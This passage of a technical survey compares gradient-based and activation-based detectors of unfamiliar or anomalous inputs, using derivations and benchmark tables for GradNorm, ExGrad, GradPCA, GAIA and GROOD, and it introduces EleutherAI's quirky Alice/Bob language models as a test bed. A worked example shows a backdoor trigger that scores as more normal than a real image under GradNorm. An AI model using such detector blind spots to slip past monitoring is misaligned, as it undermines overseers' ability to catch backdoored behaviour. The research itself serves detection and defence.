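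Derivatives can also help a detector when there are fewer of them than activations. A covariance matrix for 4,096 activations has 8.4 million distinct entries, and an estimate from fewer than 4,097 trusted inputs can't be inverted. The matrix for 32 head attributions has 528 distinct entries, which a few hundred trusted inputs can estimate reasonably well. But an activation detector could get the same benefit by keeping only 32 well-chosen directions, so a fair test has to account for the difference in the number of features.

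## What gradient scores measure, by derivation and ablation

The simplest way to use a parameter gradient is to keep only its size. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) introduced GradNorm, which uses this size to detect images from outside the training distribution. GradNorm became the standard example of a gradient-based detector, but its best version can be computed without taking a gradient, and that version's formula shows why it can't distinguish one reason for an output from another.

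### GradNorm

In place of the unknown correct label, GradNorm uses an artificial target: the uniform distribution $u$, which gives each of the $C$ classes a probability of $1/C$. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $u$ and the network's predicted probabilities $p$. It is zero for a uniform prediction and grows as the prediction becomes more lopsided. The score is the L1 norm, or sum of absolute values, of the gradient with respect to some set of weights $w$:

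$$S(x) = \left\| \frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u \,\|\, p)}{\partial w} \right\|_1.$$

Huang and colleagues treated high scores as normal because they expected a network to be more confident about familiar images than about unfamiliar ones, which would make both the loss and its gradient larger for familiar images.

They tested this on a ResNetv2-101 classifier for ImageNet-1K, with images from iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures as the foreign sets. FPR95 averaged 54.70%, which is 16.33 points lower than the 71.03% of the best earlier method, the energy score. For logits $f_k$, the energy score is $\log \sum_k e^{f_k}$, which is usually close to the largest logit. AUROC was 0.863, compared with 0.827 for the energy score and 0.620 for the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues.

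The choice of weights mattered a great deal. FPR95 was 54.70% with the gradient for the last layer's weights alone, 69.35% with the gradient for all weights, and between 65% and 75% with the gradient for any one of the four earlier blocks of layers. This fits poorly with the idea that the gradient reveals how the network reached its answer, since the earlier layers do most of the computation.

### The last-layer score without a gradient

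Let $h$ be the last hidden layer's activations, so that the logits are $f = W^\top h + b$ and the probabilities are $p = \mathrm{softmax}(f/T)$. The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and larger values flatten the prediction. The loss is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u\,\|\,p) = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_k \frac{f_k}{T} + \log \sum_k e^{f_k/T} - \log C,$$

and its derivative with respect to one logit is

$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\partial f_k} = \frac{1}{T}\left(p_k - \frac{1}{C}\right).$$

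The weight $W_{ik}$ affects only logit $k$, at the rate $h_i$. The gradient for that weight is therefore $h_i\,(p_k - 1/C)/T$, and summing the absolute values over all weights gives

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{T}\,\|h\|_1 \sum_{k=1}^{C} \left| p_k - \frac{1}{C} \right|.$$

The first factor is the size of the hidden layer's activations. The second measures how far the prediction is from uniform. Both are available after an ordinary forward pass.

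With three classes, $T = 1$ and a hidden norm of 10, the probabilities (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) have distances from 1/3 that sum to 1.133, so the score is 11.3. For (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the distances sum to 0.133 and the score is 1.3. The hidden norm can cancel this difference, since an input with the first set of probabilities and a norm of 1.18 would also score 1.3.

Huang and colleagues derived this formula themselves and presented it as a strength, because the score combines information from the features and the output. Their measurements support combining the two, since the hidden norm alone gave an FPR95 of 71.00% and the output factor alone gave 73.18%, both far worse than the product.

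Their temperature experiments provide an independent check on the formula. At a very low temperature, the top class gets almost all the probability on nearly every input, so the output factor becomes constant and only the hidden norm can affect the ranking. At $T = 0.0625$ they measured an AUROC of 0.747, the same to three decimals as the hidden norm alone.

The formula also explains why the uniform target matters. If the target is the network's top class instead, the same derivation gives $2\,\|h\|_1\,(1 - p_{\max})/T$, where $p_{\max}$ is that class's probability. In the example, the confident input scores 2 and the uncertain one 12, so low scores should count as normal. But familiar ImageNet images tend to have larger hidden norms, which raise their scores, so the two factors push the score in opposite directions. On SUN, FPR95 was 48.35 points higher with the top-class target than with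 the uniform one.

### Different routes, identical scores

Two inputs with the same output probabilities and the same hidden norm get the same GradNorm score, whatever happened in the rest of the network. Suppose the last hidden layer has two units, one that responds to wings and one to a backdoor's checkerboard trigger. Each adds 0.289 to the "airplane" logit per unit of activation and leaves the logits of the other two classes at zero. A picture of an airplane produces the activations $h = (10, 0)$, and a picture of a frog with the trigger produces $h = (0, 10)$. Both give an "airplane" logit of 2.89, probabilities of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and a score of 11.3.

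With a stronger trigger, $h = (0, 20)$, the probability of "airplane" rises to 0.994 and the score to 26.4, so the backdoored frog looks more normal under GradNorm than the real airplane does. A Mahalanobis detector fitted to ordinary airplane pictures would flag both triggered inputs, because they activate a unit that stays at zero on those pictures.

The full gradient differs between the two routes. For the real airplane, only the weights leaving the wing unit have nonzero gradients, and for the triggered frog, only those leaving the checkerboard unit. The norm adds up the entries and so loses which unit was active. The full gradient contains this information only because $h$ is one of its two factors, so a detector could read it directly from the activations.

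### ExGrad and the gradient-free terms

Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, asked whether gradient scores in general detect foreign inputs well, and whether they have any advantage over simpler scores that need no gradient. Their own proposal, ExGrad, replaces the uniform target with labels drawn from the network's prediction, and takes the norm before averaging over labels instead of afterward:

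$$S_{\mathrm{EG}}(x) = \sum_k p_k \left\| \nabla_w \log p_k \right\|_1.$$

For the last layer, the gradient of $\log p_k$ has the L1 norm $2(1-p_k)\|h\|_1/T$, which gives

$$S_{\mathrm{EG}}(x) = \frac{2}{T}\,\|h\|_1 \sum_k p_k (1 - p_k).$$

This is again a hidden norm multiplied by a function of the output. The sum is small for confident predictions, so low scores count as normal. The two inputs in the three-class example score 3.7 and 13.2.

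The output factors of GradNorm and ExGrad require no gradient, and Igoe and colleagues compared them with seven gradient scores. They used classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10, treating each dataset in turn as normal and the other two as foreign. The table gives the mean AUROC over the six pairings.

| Score | All weights | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 norm of the average gradient, labels from the prediction | 0.725 | 0.741 |
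| Average L1 norm, uniform labels | 0.825 | 0.850 |
| Average squared L2 norm, uniform labels | 0.867 | 0.887 |
| GradNorm: L1 norm of the average gradient, uniform labels | 0.892 | 0.906 |
| Average squared L2 norm, labels from the prediction, reweighted | 0.921 | 0.910 |
| Average squared L2 norm, labels from the prediction | 0.921 | 0.919 |
| ExGrad: average L1 norm, labels from the prediction | 0.926 | 0.925 |
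| ExGrad's output factor, no gradient | 0.933 | |
| GradNorm's output factor, no gradient | 0.935 | |

Both gradient-free terms beat every gradient score on average. Their lead over ExGrad is small compared with how much results vary between pairings, but the gradient clearly added nothing. Including the whole network improved three of the seven scores by at most 0.011 and worsened the other four by up to 0.025.

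The score in the first row should not work. As written, the average gradient is $\sum_k p_k \nabla \log p_k = \sum_k \nabla p_k$, which is zero for every input because the probabilities sum to 1. An AUROC above 0.7 must therefore come from rounding errors or from code that differs from the formula.

For the last layer, GradNorm is its output factor multiplied by the hidden norm, so the hidden norm must explain the drop from 0.935 for the output factor to 0.906 for GradNorm. Multiplying by the hidden norm lowered the result on five of the six pairings, but raised AUROC from 0.948 to 0.995 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. On that pairing, ExGrad did worse than its own output factor. Its formula predicts this if large hidden norms are a sign of normal images, because multiplying by them helps a score that should be high for those images, like GradNorm, and hurts one that should be low, like ExGrad.

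These tasks favor the gradient-free terms because both terms depend only on the output probabilities, which differ a lot between digits and small photographs. If normal and anomalous inputs had the same output probabilities, as in the airplane example, both terms would do no better than chance at detecting outputs produced for anomalous reasons.

### Larger images and a gradient-free framework

On ImageNet, the output probabilities alone no longer match GradNorm. When Igoe and colleagues repeated Huang and colleagues' test, GradNorm reached an AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.816 for its output factor alone. Large networks are often overconfident about out-of-distribution images, and the hidden norm supplies some of the information that the probabilities lack.

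GradNorm can be improved without using gradients. Igoe and colleagues generalized the formula into what they call an encoding-output composition, the product of any function $U$ of the hidden activations and any function $V$ of the output. With the hidden L1 norm as $U$ and the energy score as $V$, the product averaged an AUROC of 0.879 and beat GradNorm on all four foreign sets. They also tried 48 combinations of norm and output score. The best, a norm of order 0.3 with the energy score, reached 0.917, but they chose it on the test data, so 0.917 is too optimistic.

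ExGrad did badly on ImageNet, at 0.694. The conflict between its two factors offers only a partial explanation, because the output factor did worse with the hidden norm (0.748) than without it (0.799) even after Igoe and colleagues reversed one factor so that both pointed the same way. They don't know why including the hidden norm still lowered the score.

They concluded that GradNorm works because it combines hidden activations with outputs. They accept that gradients may contain useful information, but think that existing methods use only information a detector could get more easily without them.

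### The feature-extraction hypothesis

Lee and AlRegib, who proposed gradient-based detection in 2020, gave an older explanation of why gradients should help. Igoe and colleagues call it the feature-extraction hypothesis. Most of a deep network extracts features, and these should already suit familiar inputs. If learning a new input would require large changes throughout the network, the input must contain something the features don't capture.

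This predicts larger gradients for foreign inputs, while GradNorm relies on smaller ones, even though both methods use a uniform target. Igoe and colleagues also object that the gradient at a single input is a poor measure of learning. The network can make its prediction for one image uniform without learning better features, because its other predictions are free to change.

To test the hypothesis more fairly, they built a score called BatchGrad. It adds one training example from each class to the loss before taking the gradient, so the network would have to accommodate the new image while still classifying the old ones. If gradients detect missing features, BatchGrad should work better with all weights than with the last layer alone. Instead, its AUROC averaged 0.787 with all weights and 0.925 with the last layer alone.

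The result is weaker evidence than these averages suggest. Nearly all of the gap comes from the two pairings with CIFAR-10 as the normal set, where the full version performed at chance. On the other four, both versions averaged about 0.93. The last-layer version also gave almost the same results as plain ExGrad on every pairing, so the added training examples probably had little effect in that version. Igoe and colleagues do show that GradNorm's formula explains its success without the hypothesis. BatchGrad does little to settle the separate question of whether gradients in earlier layers can reveal missing features.

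### GradNorm on newer benchmarks

GradNorm has done poorly in later tests. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) evaluated it alongside dozens of other methods in a shared framework. The table shows AUROC on near and far foreign sets for GradNorm, the probability of the top class, and the Mahalanobis distance.

| Normal set | GradNorm | Top-class probability | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
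| CIFAR-10 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.84 / 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.59 / 0.69 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.73 / 0.84 | 0.83 / 0.90 | 0.62 / 0.75 |
| ImageNet-1K | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.76 / 0.85 | 0.55 / 0.74 |

GradNorm beats the top-class probability, the most basic method in the field, only on the far sets for ImageNet-1K. It does better than the Mahalanobis distance on both ImageNet benchmarks but much worse on CIFAR-10, so these results don't favor activations or gradients in general.

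GradNorm's collapse on CIFAR-10 contrasts with Huang and colleagues' own AUROC of 0.931 on that dataset. Three of their four foreign sets are also among the benchmark's far sets, but they used a ResNet-20, while Zhang and colleagues used a ResNet-18. When only the top class has a probability above $1/C$, GradNorm's output factor equals $2(p_{\max} - 1/C)$, which ranks inputs exactly as the top-class probability does, and that ranking works well on CIFAR-10. If the benchmark used the last-layer version, the hidden norm probably ruined the ranking, presumably because foreign images produced larger activations than familiar ones.

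The architecture has an even bigger effect on ImageNet. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) reports mean AUROCs for GradNorm of 0.816 on a ResNet-50, 0.569 on a RegNet, and 0.405 and 0.415 on two vision transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). The values below 0.5 mean that GradNorm tended to rate unfamiliar images as more normal than familiar ones on both transformers. The top-class probability had an AUROC of about 0.80 or above on all four networks.

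Gursoy and Mansard also used ten standard attacks to alter familiar images so that the classifier would mislabel them. These images come closer than foreign photographs to making the classifier answer for an abnormal reason, because they still look ordinary. GradNorm's mean AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is about chance. Distance to the nearest stored activations did only slightly better, at 0.55 to 0.59.

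Training also affects how well GradNorm works, even within one architecture. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models that differed only in how they were trained. They list GradNorm among the weaker methods, but found that it performed at or near its best on the model with standard training, which suggests that its design suits that kind of model. They classify GradNorm as the study's only gradient method, although by its formula it belongs in their "hybrid" group, which combines the output with the last hidden layer.

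### Newer local scores

Two detectors from 2026 use different local quantities, but both quantities can reduce to information from the output and the last layer. Gursoy and Mansard's detector includes a "Boundary-Probe", which estimates how far the features would have to move to erase the network's preference for its top class. It divides the margin between the top logit and the average of the next four by the length of the margin's gradient with respect to late features. If a linear classifier takes those features directly as input, the gradient is the top class's weight vector minus the average of the four runners-up's weight vectors. This gradient is the same for every input with the same top class and runners-up, so the probe is a rescaled margin. Gursoy and Mansard found that the probe closely followed the network's confidence on normal images but added some independent information under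 attack.

Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the total curvature of the loss (the trace of its matrix of second derivatives). Across a whole CIFAR-10 network, it was about 2,900 on familiar images and 20,900 on near foreign ones. For ImageNet-1K, it rose from about 26,800 on familiar images to 46,500 on near foreign sets and 61,300 on far ones.

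Computing this curvature for every input is expensive, so their detector, FOLD, uses the curvature of the energy score with respect to the last hidden layer. Before FOLD's normalization of the features, and with $w_k$ for the weight vector of class $k$, this is

$$\sum_k p_k \|w_k\|^2 - \Big\| \sum_k p_k w_k \Big\|^2.$$

The weights are fixed, so only the probabilities vary between inputs. If the weight vectors all had length 1 and were at right angles to one another, the expression would equal $\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$, which is ExGrad's output factor. FOLD improved average AUROC by 1.63 points over earlier methods, using about as much compute as a forward pass. This result is useful for detecting foreign images, but it doesn't show that the curvature of the whole network, which the lower-compute version replaces, contains information about reasons.

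### Earlier layers and gradient directions

The argument against GradNorm is exact only for norms of last-layer gradients. For a fully connected layer that receives the activations $a$, the gradient of the same loss has the norm

$$\frac{1}{T}\,\|a\|_1\,\big\|J^\top (p - u)\big\|_1,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the layer's output before its nonlinear function. For the last layer, $J$ is the identity matrix and drops out, which removes local computation from the score. In earlier layers it remains. Two inputs with the same probabilities and the same last-layer norm can then get different scores if different units are on along the way. (Convolutional layers reuse each weight at many positions, so their gradients add up many such products and the norm doesn't factor this neatly.)

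The case against gradients in earlier layers therefore rests only on experiments. Huang and colleagues and Igoe and colleagues found little or no benefit from including them, but they tested only norms and only foreign images, a task on which confidence alone works well. A norm is also a poor summary of an earlier layer's gradient, because very different Jacobians can produce gradients of the same size. A detector that uses gradient directions as features would keep these differences and might be able to separate normal from anomalous reasons. Neither the factorization nor the ablations rule this out.

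## Image classifiers: the same scoring rules on activations and on gradients

A detector that keeps a parameter gradient's direction as well as its length can use the gradient as a feature vector in an ordinary scoring rule. *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) did this for image classifiers and ran the same rules on the networks' activations for comparison. On ImageNet, five of the six rules separated familiar from unfamiliar images better with gradients. However, only two of the six comparisons changed only the features, and those two gave opposite results.

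### Compressing the gradient

To avoid needing the correct label, Wu and colleagues take the gradient of the energy score with its sign reversed, which depends only on the logits $f_k$:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}, \qquad \nabla_w E = -\sum_k p_k \nabla_w f_k.$$

Apart from its sign, this gradient is an average of the logits' gradients, weighted by the predicted probabilities $p_k$. If the network gives "airplane" a probability of 0.99, this average nearly equals the gradient of the "airplane" logit. Wu and colleagues compute the gradient for the whole network, subtract the mean over the training images and divide each entry by its typical size, so that weights with large gradients don't dominate.

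As with language models, the full gradient is too big to compare directly. Storing a ResNet-50's gradients for the 50,000 training images in the ImageNet sample would take 5 terabytes at four bytes per number. Distances are also unreliable in a space with so many dimensions, because all pairs of points tend to be about equally far apart.

They therefore project each gradient onto a small number of directions, either the principal components of the training gradients or the average gradient of each class. An iterative method can find the principal components without storing the covariance matrix. The class averages work because images of the same class produce similar gradients. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, computing the ten class averages took about 20 seconds, while computing 200 principal components took 14 hours.

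For familiar test images, the 200 principal components keep much more of the gradient than the ten class averages do. The part outside the components has 8% of the gradient's length, compared with 68% for the part outside the class averages. For house numbers, a foreign set, the part outside the components has 87% of the length. Projecting gradients onto the components also makes distance better at separating foreign images from familiar ones. A foreign image is 1.4 times as far from its nearest training gradient as a familiar image is in the full space, and 3.8 times as far in the 200-dimensional space.

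### Six rules on ImageNet

The main test used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, the four usual foreign sets, and the 1,000 class averages as directions. Four of the six scoring rules are the top-class probability, the energy score, the Mahalanobis distance, and KNN, which is the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example. The other two, ReAct and BATS, clip extreme values before computing the energy score. The table gives the mean AUROC over all four foreign sets and over the three other than Places.

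| Rule | Extra classifier for gradients | Activations | Gradients | Activations, no Places | Gradients, no Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | yes | 0.828 | 0.919 | 0.835 | 0.892 |
| Energy score | yes | 0.871 | 0.931 | 0.880 | 0.908 |
| ReAct | yes | 0.933 | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.939 |
| BATS | yes | 0.870 | 0.954 | 0.880 | 0.939 |
| Mahalanobis | no | 0.641 | 0.493 | 0.690 | 0.531 |
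| KNN | no | 0.853 | 0.876 | 0.878 | 0.851 |

FPR95, averaged over the four sets, followed the same pattern. Switching from activations to gradients lowered it from 30.7% to 23.0% with ReAct, the best rule on activations, and from 57.5% to 27.9% with the energy score. It rose from 81.5% to 87.3% with the Mahalanobis distance.

Places has a large effect on these averages. Four of the gradient detectors had an FPR95 of 0.00% on it, meaning they caught every foreign image. On SUN, which also contains photographs of scenes, the same four had an FPR95 between 45% and 68%. With the other three networks Wu and colleagues tested, no gradient detector had an FPR95 below 35% on Places. Wu and colleagues take the perfect scores as a sign that ImageNet and Places differ greatly in gradient space. A quirk in how the images were prepared for this one network seems at least as likely an explanation, though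 this is a guess. With Places left out of the averages, ReAct does about equally well on both kinds of features, and KNN does better on activations.

Another problem is that the first four rules need logits, which a projected gradient doesn't provide. Wu and colleagues get them by training a small classifier, a normalization step followed by one linear layer, to predict the labels of training images from their projected gradients. The activation versions use the network's original logits, so the two versions differ in their classifiers as well as their features. To isolate the effect of the features, one would have to train the same kind of small classifier on activations too.

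They also changed the clipping rules for gradients, so that ReAct and BATS clip only the last 50 of the 1,000 dimensions, because clipping them all gave worse results than no clipping. On activations, BATS barely differed from the plain energy score with ResNet-50, and matched it to every reported digit with MobileNet-v2 and DenseNet-121. Its clipping evidently had almost no effect there, so we can learn little about gradients from the big improvement with BATS.

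The best AUROC with gradients was higher than the best with activations on all four ImageNet networks, by 0.011 to 0.025. This gain is useful but much smaller than the gains in most rows of the table, and it may be the only one that matters to someone choosing a detector.

### The two clean comparisons

The Mahalanobis distance's AUROC fell from 0.641 on activations to 0.493, about chance, on gradients. It was already weak on activations, as it usually is on ImageNet, and Wu and colleagues did not try it on the other ImageNet networks. A scoring rule therefore can't be assumed to perform as well on one kind of feature as on another. KNN did much better on the same gradient vectors, so the Mahalanobis distance's failure doesn't mean they lack information.

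KNN gives the best evidence for using gradients, although its ImageNet results are uneven. With ResNet-50, gradients raised its AUROC on iNaturalist from 0.854 to 0.912 but lowered it on SUN from 0.816 to 0.669. With a vision transformer, the average hardly changed (0.841 and 0.845). MobileNet-v2 (0.510 to 0.822) and DenseNet-121 (0.471 to 0.741) show much larger gains, but only because KNN on their activations was no better than chance. On iNaturalist, it scored most foreign images as more normal than familiar ones, so that baseline was probably faulty.

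The CIFAR-10 results are more consistent. KNN did better on gradients with all four networks:

| Network | KNN on activations | KNN on gradients |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.958 | 0.963 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 0.890 | 0.928 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.901 | 0.906 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 0.961 | 0.967 |

Gradients also helped slightly on two harder foreign sets, CIFAR-100 (0.905 to 0.915) and Tiny-ImageNet (0.907 to 0.909). But the result depends on the projection. With ten class averages instead of 200 principal components, gradients had an AUROC of 0.946 on ResNet-18, below the 0.958 for activations.

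Even these comparisons don't isolate local computation. The distance rules use activations from one late layer, whereas the gradient covers weights throughout the network and so contains every layer's incoming activations. KNN on gradients might do better because it uses activations from many layers. Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector improved greatly when they combined several layers, and Wu and colleagues deliberately left that step out of their version. Activations from several layers, projected to 200 dimensions, would be a much better baseline.

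### Adding the two scores

Wu and colleagues also added the score from activations to the score from gradients, with equal weight. For ReAct on ImageNet, FPR95 was 30.70% with activations, 23.03% with gradients and 19.55% with the sum, and AUROC was 0.933, 0.955 and 0.961, respectively. For KNN on CIFAR-10, AUROC was 0.963 with gradients alone and 0.968 with the sum.

The sum can beat both of its parts only if they make partly different mistakes. ReAct did better with activations on SUN but with gradients on Textures. If both scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, the sum would have an AUROC of about 0.988 with independent errors, and an AUROC of 0.961 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.6 between the errors. This is only a rough estimate, because the figures are averages over four foreign sets, including the suspicious Places result.

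Activation and gradient scores can make different mistakes even if gradients contain nothing that activations lack. Two activation detectors that use different layers or rules can also improve each other, and Wu and colleagues borrowed the idea of combining scores from a method that doesn't use gradients. The sum's performance is still a good reason to use both scores if there is time for a backward pass, which took up nearly all of the roughly 0.7 seconds needed to score an image in their tests.

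### Gradients and the normal subspace

Other detectors measure how much of a gradient lies inside the subspace that familiar images occupy. Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, take the gradient of the largest logit, center it to get $g$, and project it onto the principal components of the class-average gradients. If $P$ is the projection, the score is

$$s(x) = \frac{\|P g\|}{\|g\|},$$

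the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the subspace. It is 1 for a gradient that lies entirely inside. Wu and colleagues' 200-component figures would correspond to cosines of about 0.997 for familiar images and 0.49 for house numbers.

Seleznova and colleagues tested detectors on pairs of networks with similar accuracy. One network in each pair had been pretrained on a large general dataset, and the other had been trained only on the dataset in question. Detectors that look for a departure from a regular pattern (GradPCA, KNN and the Mahalanobis distance) tended to excel on the pretrained networks. Detectors that look for signs of abnormal behavior, such as the energy score and the gradient method GAIA, did relatively better on the others. Both groups include gradient methods and methods that use no parameter gradients. In these tests, the type of detector and the network's training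 predicted success better than whether the detector used gradients or activations. GradPCA had the highest average performance and ranked in the top three in almost every setting.

A projected gradient may still contain no information about local computation. Behpour, Doan and colleagues (2023), in *GradOrth*, use the last layer's gradient with GradNorm's uniform target. This gradient is the product of an error vector $e = p - u$ and the activations $h$ that enter the layer. They project it onto a subspace $S$ that they compute from familiar activations, and take the length of the result. Since the projection affects only $h$, the score is

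$$\|e\| \cdot \|P_S h\|,$$

the distance of the prediction from uniform multiplied by the length of the activations inside the normal subspace. Like GradNorm's last-layer score, it requires no backward pass. It is nevertheless a strong detector of foreign images. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, its FPR95 averaged 18.6%, about 4 points lower than that of ASH, which removes most of the smaller activations.

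### GAIA: attributions that fail to settle

*GAIA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) starts from attribution maps, which show which parts of an image contributed to a classifier's answer. These maps usually pick out the object in a familiar image, but they look scattered when the image is unfamiliar. The detector measures this disorder in the gradients of the logits with respect to the network's feature maps, so unlike GradOrth it uses local computation.

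One version, GAIA-Z, computes the share of nonzero gradients in each channel of a feature map. Familiar images produce many exact zeros, and unfamiliar ones produce far fewer. In a ReLU network, a gradient is exactly zero if every path from that unit to the output passes through a unit that is off, so the share of nonzero gradients is a crude summary of which units are on. The other version, GAIA-A, divides the average gradient in each channel by the square root of a similar average at the last feature map. Both versions square the values from all channels and layers, add them and take the square root. Neither version needs stored familiar images.

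On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34, GAIA-Z had an FPR95 of 3.3%, compared with 26.4% for ASH and 33.2% for KNN on activations. Activation methods did better on ImageNet, where ASH had an FPR95 of 32.2%, compared with 37.4% for GAIA-A and 52.9% for GAIA-Z. Chen and colleagues also report that GAIA works poorly on vision transformers, where attribution methods are less reliable.

Some of GAIA's advantage seems to come from the particular networks and foreign sets. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.993 in the original test but only 0.921 on far foreign sets in a later comparison that used three ResNet-18 networks. Those networks differed only in their random starting points, yet results on near sets had a standard deviation of 0.10 across them, which is a serious practical weakness.

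### Gradient methods that reduce to activations

El Araby, Sahoo and colleagues (2025), in *GROOD*, rely on the tendency of well-trained networks to gather each class's last-layer activations around one point. They store the center $c_k$ of each class and add an artificial center $c_0$ for foreign images. To build $c_0$, they mix early activations of training images with the average for the second most likely class, run the mixtures through the remaining layers and average the results. They then treat negative distances to all the centers as logits, which gives a probability $p_0$ that the image is foreign. Their feature is the gradient of the loss with respect to $c_0$:

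$$g(h) = p_0(h)\,\frac{h - c_0}{\|h - c_0\|}.$$

The score is the distance from this vector to the nearest training image's vector. An image with $p_0 = 0.6$ has a vector of length 0.6, while familiar images with $p_0$ near 0.02 all have vectors close to the origin, so the distance then mostly measures $p_0$. An ablation on CIFAR-10 is consistent with this. The size of the gradient alone gave an AUROC of 0.924 on far foreign sets, compared with 0.938 for the full method and 0.843 for the plain distance to $c_0$.

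GROOD takes the gradient with respect to an artificial point outside the network, so the gradient contains no derivative of the classifier itself. The score depends only on the last-layer activations $h$. GROOD's improvement over KNN is evidence that it measures distances between activations better.

Gradient Short-Circuit, the detector from Gu and colleagues that zeroes the features to which the top logit is most sensitive, has a similar limitation. For convolutional networks, they apply it to the last hidden layer, just before a linear classifier. The gradient of the "airplane" logit at that layer is the classifier's row of weights for "airplane", which is the same for every image the network calls an airplane. The method therefore zeroes a fixed list of features for each class. Because only the linear classifier follows this layer, the linear estimate of the new logits is exact, and even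 without the estimate, computing them wouldn't require a second pass through the whole network.

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Gradient Short-Circuit had a mean FPR95 of 24.9% over the four foreign datasets, compared with 29.9% for ConjNorm, an activation method. With ViT-B/16, the figures were 33.6% and 37.0%. The comparisons with older methods are less trustworthy. For six of them, including ReAct, KNN and the Mahalanobis distance, Gu and colleagues report the same results on ResNet-50 as on MobileNet-v2, down to the standard deviations, so at least one set must be wrong.

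### Benchmark standings

El Araby and colleagues compared 19 methods under the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol. The table gives the AUROC of five of them on near and far foreign sets. NCI is a 2025 detector that, like GROOD, relies on the clustering of last-layer activations.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN on activations | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.802 / 0.824 | 0.816 / 0.932 | 0.711 / 0.902 |
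| ASH | 0.753 / 0.785 | 0.782 / 0.806 | 0.824 / 0.939 | 0.782 / 0.951 |
| NCI | 0.888 / 0.913 | 0.810 / 0.813 | 0.835 / 0.937 | 0.786 / 0.955 |
| GAIA | 0.851 / 0.921 | 0.708 / 0.862 | 0.751 / 0.881 | 0.670 / 0.902 |
| GROOD | 0.912 / 0.938 | 0.789 / 0.844 | 0.834 / 0.922 | 0.789 / 0.948 |

The table gives eight results for each of 19 methods, and no method is best on all eight. GROOD is best on two (the near sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K), GAIA is best on one (the far sets for CIFAR-100), and methods that use activations or outputs are best on the other five. Since GROOD's score depends only on activations, GAIA is the only detector using the classifier's own derivatives that is best on any result. The table does not include Wu and colleagues' method or GradPCA.

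When papers agree on such figures, they often have not confirmed them independently. For example, *RankOOD* (2025) lists the same ImageNet-200 means and standard deviations for the top-class probability and the Mahalanobis distance as El Araby and colleagues do. Both papers evidently took them from the same earlier runs.

None of these detectors scores a classifier's full Jacobian. The Jacobian of ResNet-50's 1,000 logits with respect to the output of its third block would have about 200 million entries per image. Only average pooling and a linear layer follow the last block, so the Jacobian from there is the same for every image and would be useless as a feature. GAIA-Z comes closest to scoring the pattern of active ReLU units, but it keeps only the share of nonzero gradients in each channel. In the max network, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ have the same share of nonzero entries, so this measure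 would miss the switch between them.

### Why foreign images are a weak test of reasons

*Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as finding test inputs from outside the training categories. Such an input usually changes several things at once. For example, when a classifier is given a photograph of a plant it has no category for, the content is unfamiliar, the activations shift and the network often becomes less confident. A gradient reflects all of these changes, so a gradient-based detector's high accuracy doesn't show which of them it used.

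Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 with examples of foreign images so that its outputs would separate them from familiar ones. After that, their gradient method no longer had an advantage over the classifier's confidence alone. On CIFAR-10, the top-class probability reached an AUROC of 0.986, while the gradient method reached 0.974.

A test of reasons would have to remove these easy clues, for example by comparing images that receive the same label with the same confidence. Even then, activations might be enough, as they were for the airplane and the triggered frog. The most informative cases would be like the point (2.9, 3.0) in the max network, which a standard scoring rule on activations rates as normal.

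## Language models trained to answer in two ways

Quirky language models allow a fairer test than foreign images of whether a detector can distinguish the reasons behind an answer. A correct method and a faulty one can give the same answer to a question, and the experimenters know which method they trained the model to use. EleutherAI used these models to compare activations with attributions and probe shift, first in two blog reports and then in a paper by Johnston and colleagues in April 2025. When detectors scored questions one at a time, the three kinds of features did about equally well on Mistral 7B under one scoring rule, but on Llama 3.1 8B the gap between them depended heavily on the rule. When detectors could use a whole batch of questions, activations were clearly better on Mistral.

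### Alice's answers and Bob's rules

The questions come from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, which introduced twelve datasets in which every question has two possible answers, one for each of two characters. Alice answers correctly, while Bob follows a simple rule that leads to plausible mistakes. EleutherAI left out the datasets on capital cities and authors because its models began to overfit before they learned to answer differently for the two characters. The other ten are as follows.

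| Dataset | Question | Bob's rule | Harder questions have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, modular addition, squaring | Is this result correct? | Raise the first digit of the true result by one | larger numbers |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Check whether it lies east of Greenwich | smaller cities |
| Population | Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Check whether its country is one of the ten most populous | smaller cities |
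| Sentiment | Is this review positive or negative? | Look for any of 2,000 positive words | higher error from other language models |
| NLI (natural language inference) | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Look for a negation word in the second sentence | higher error from other language models |
| SciQ | Is this the answer to a science question about a passage? | Check whether the answer appears in the passage | higher error from other language models |

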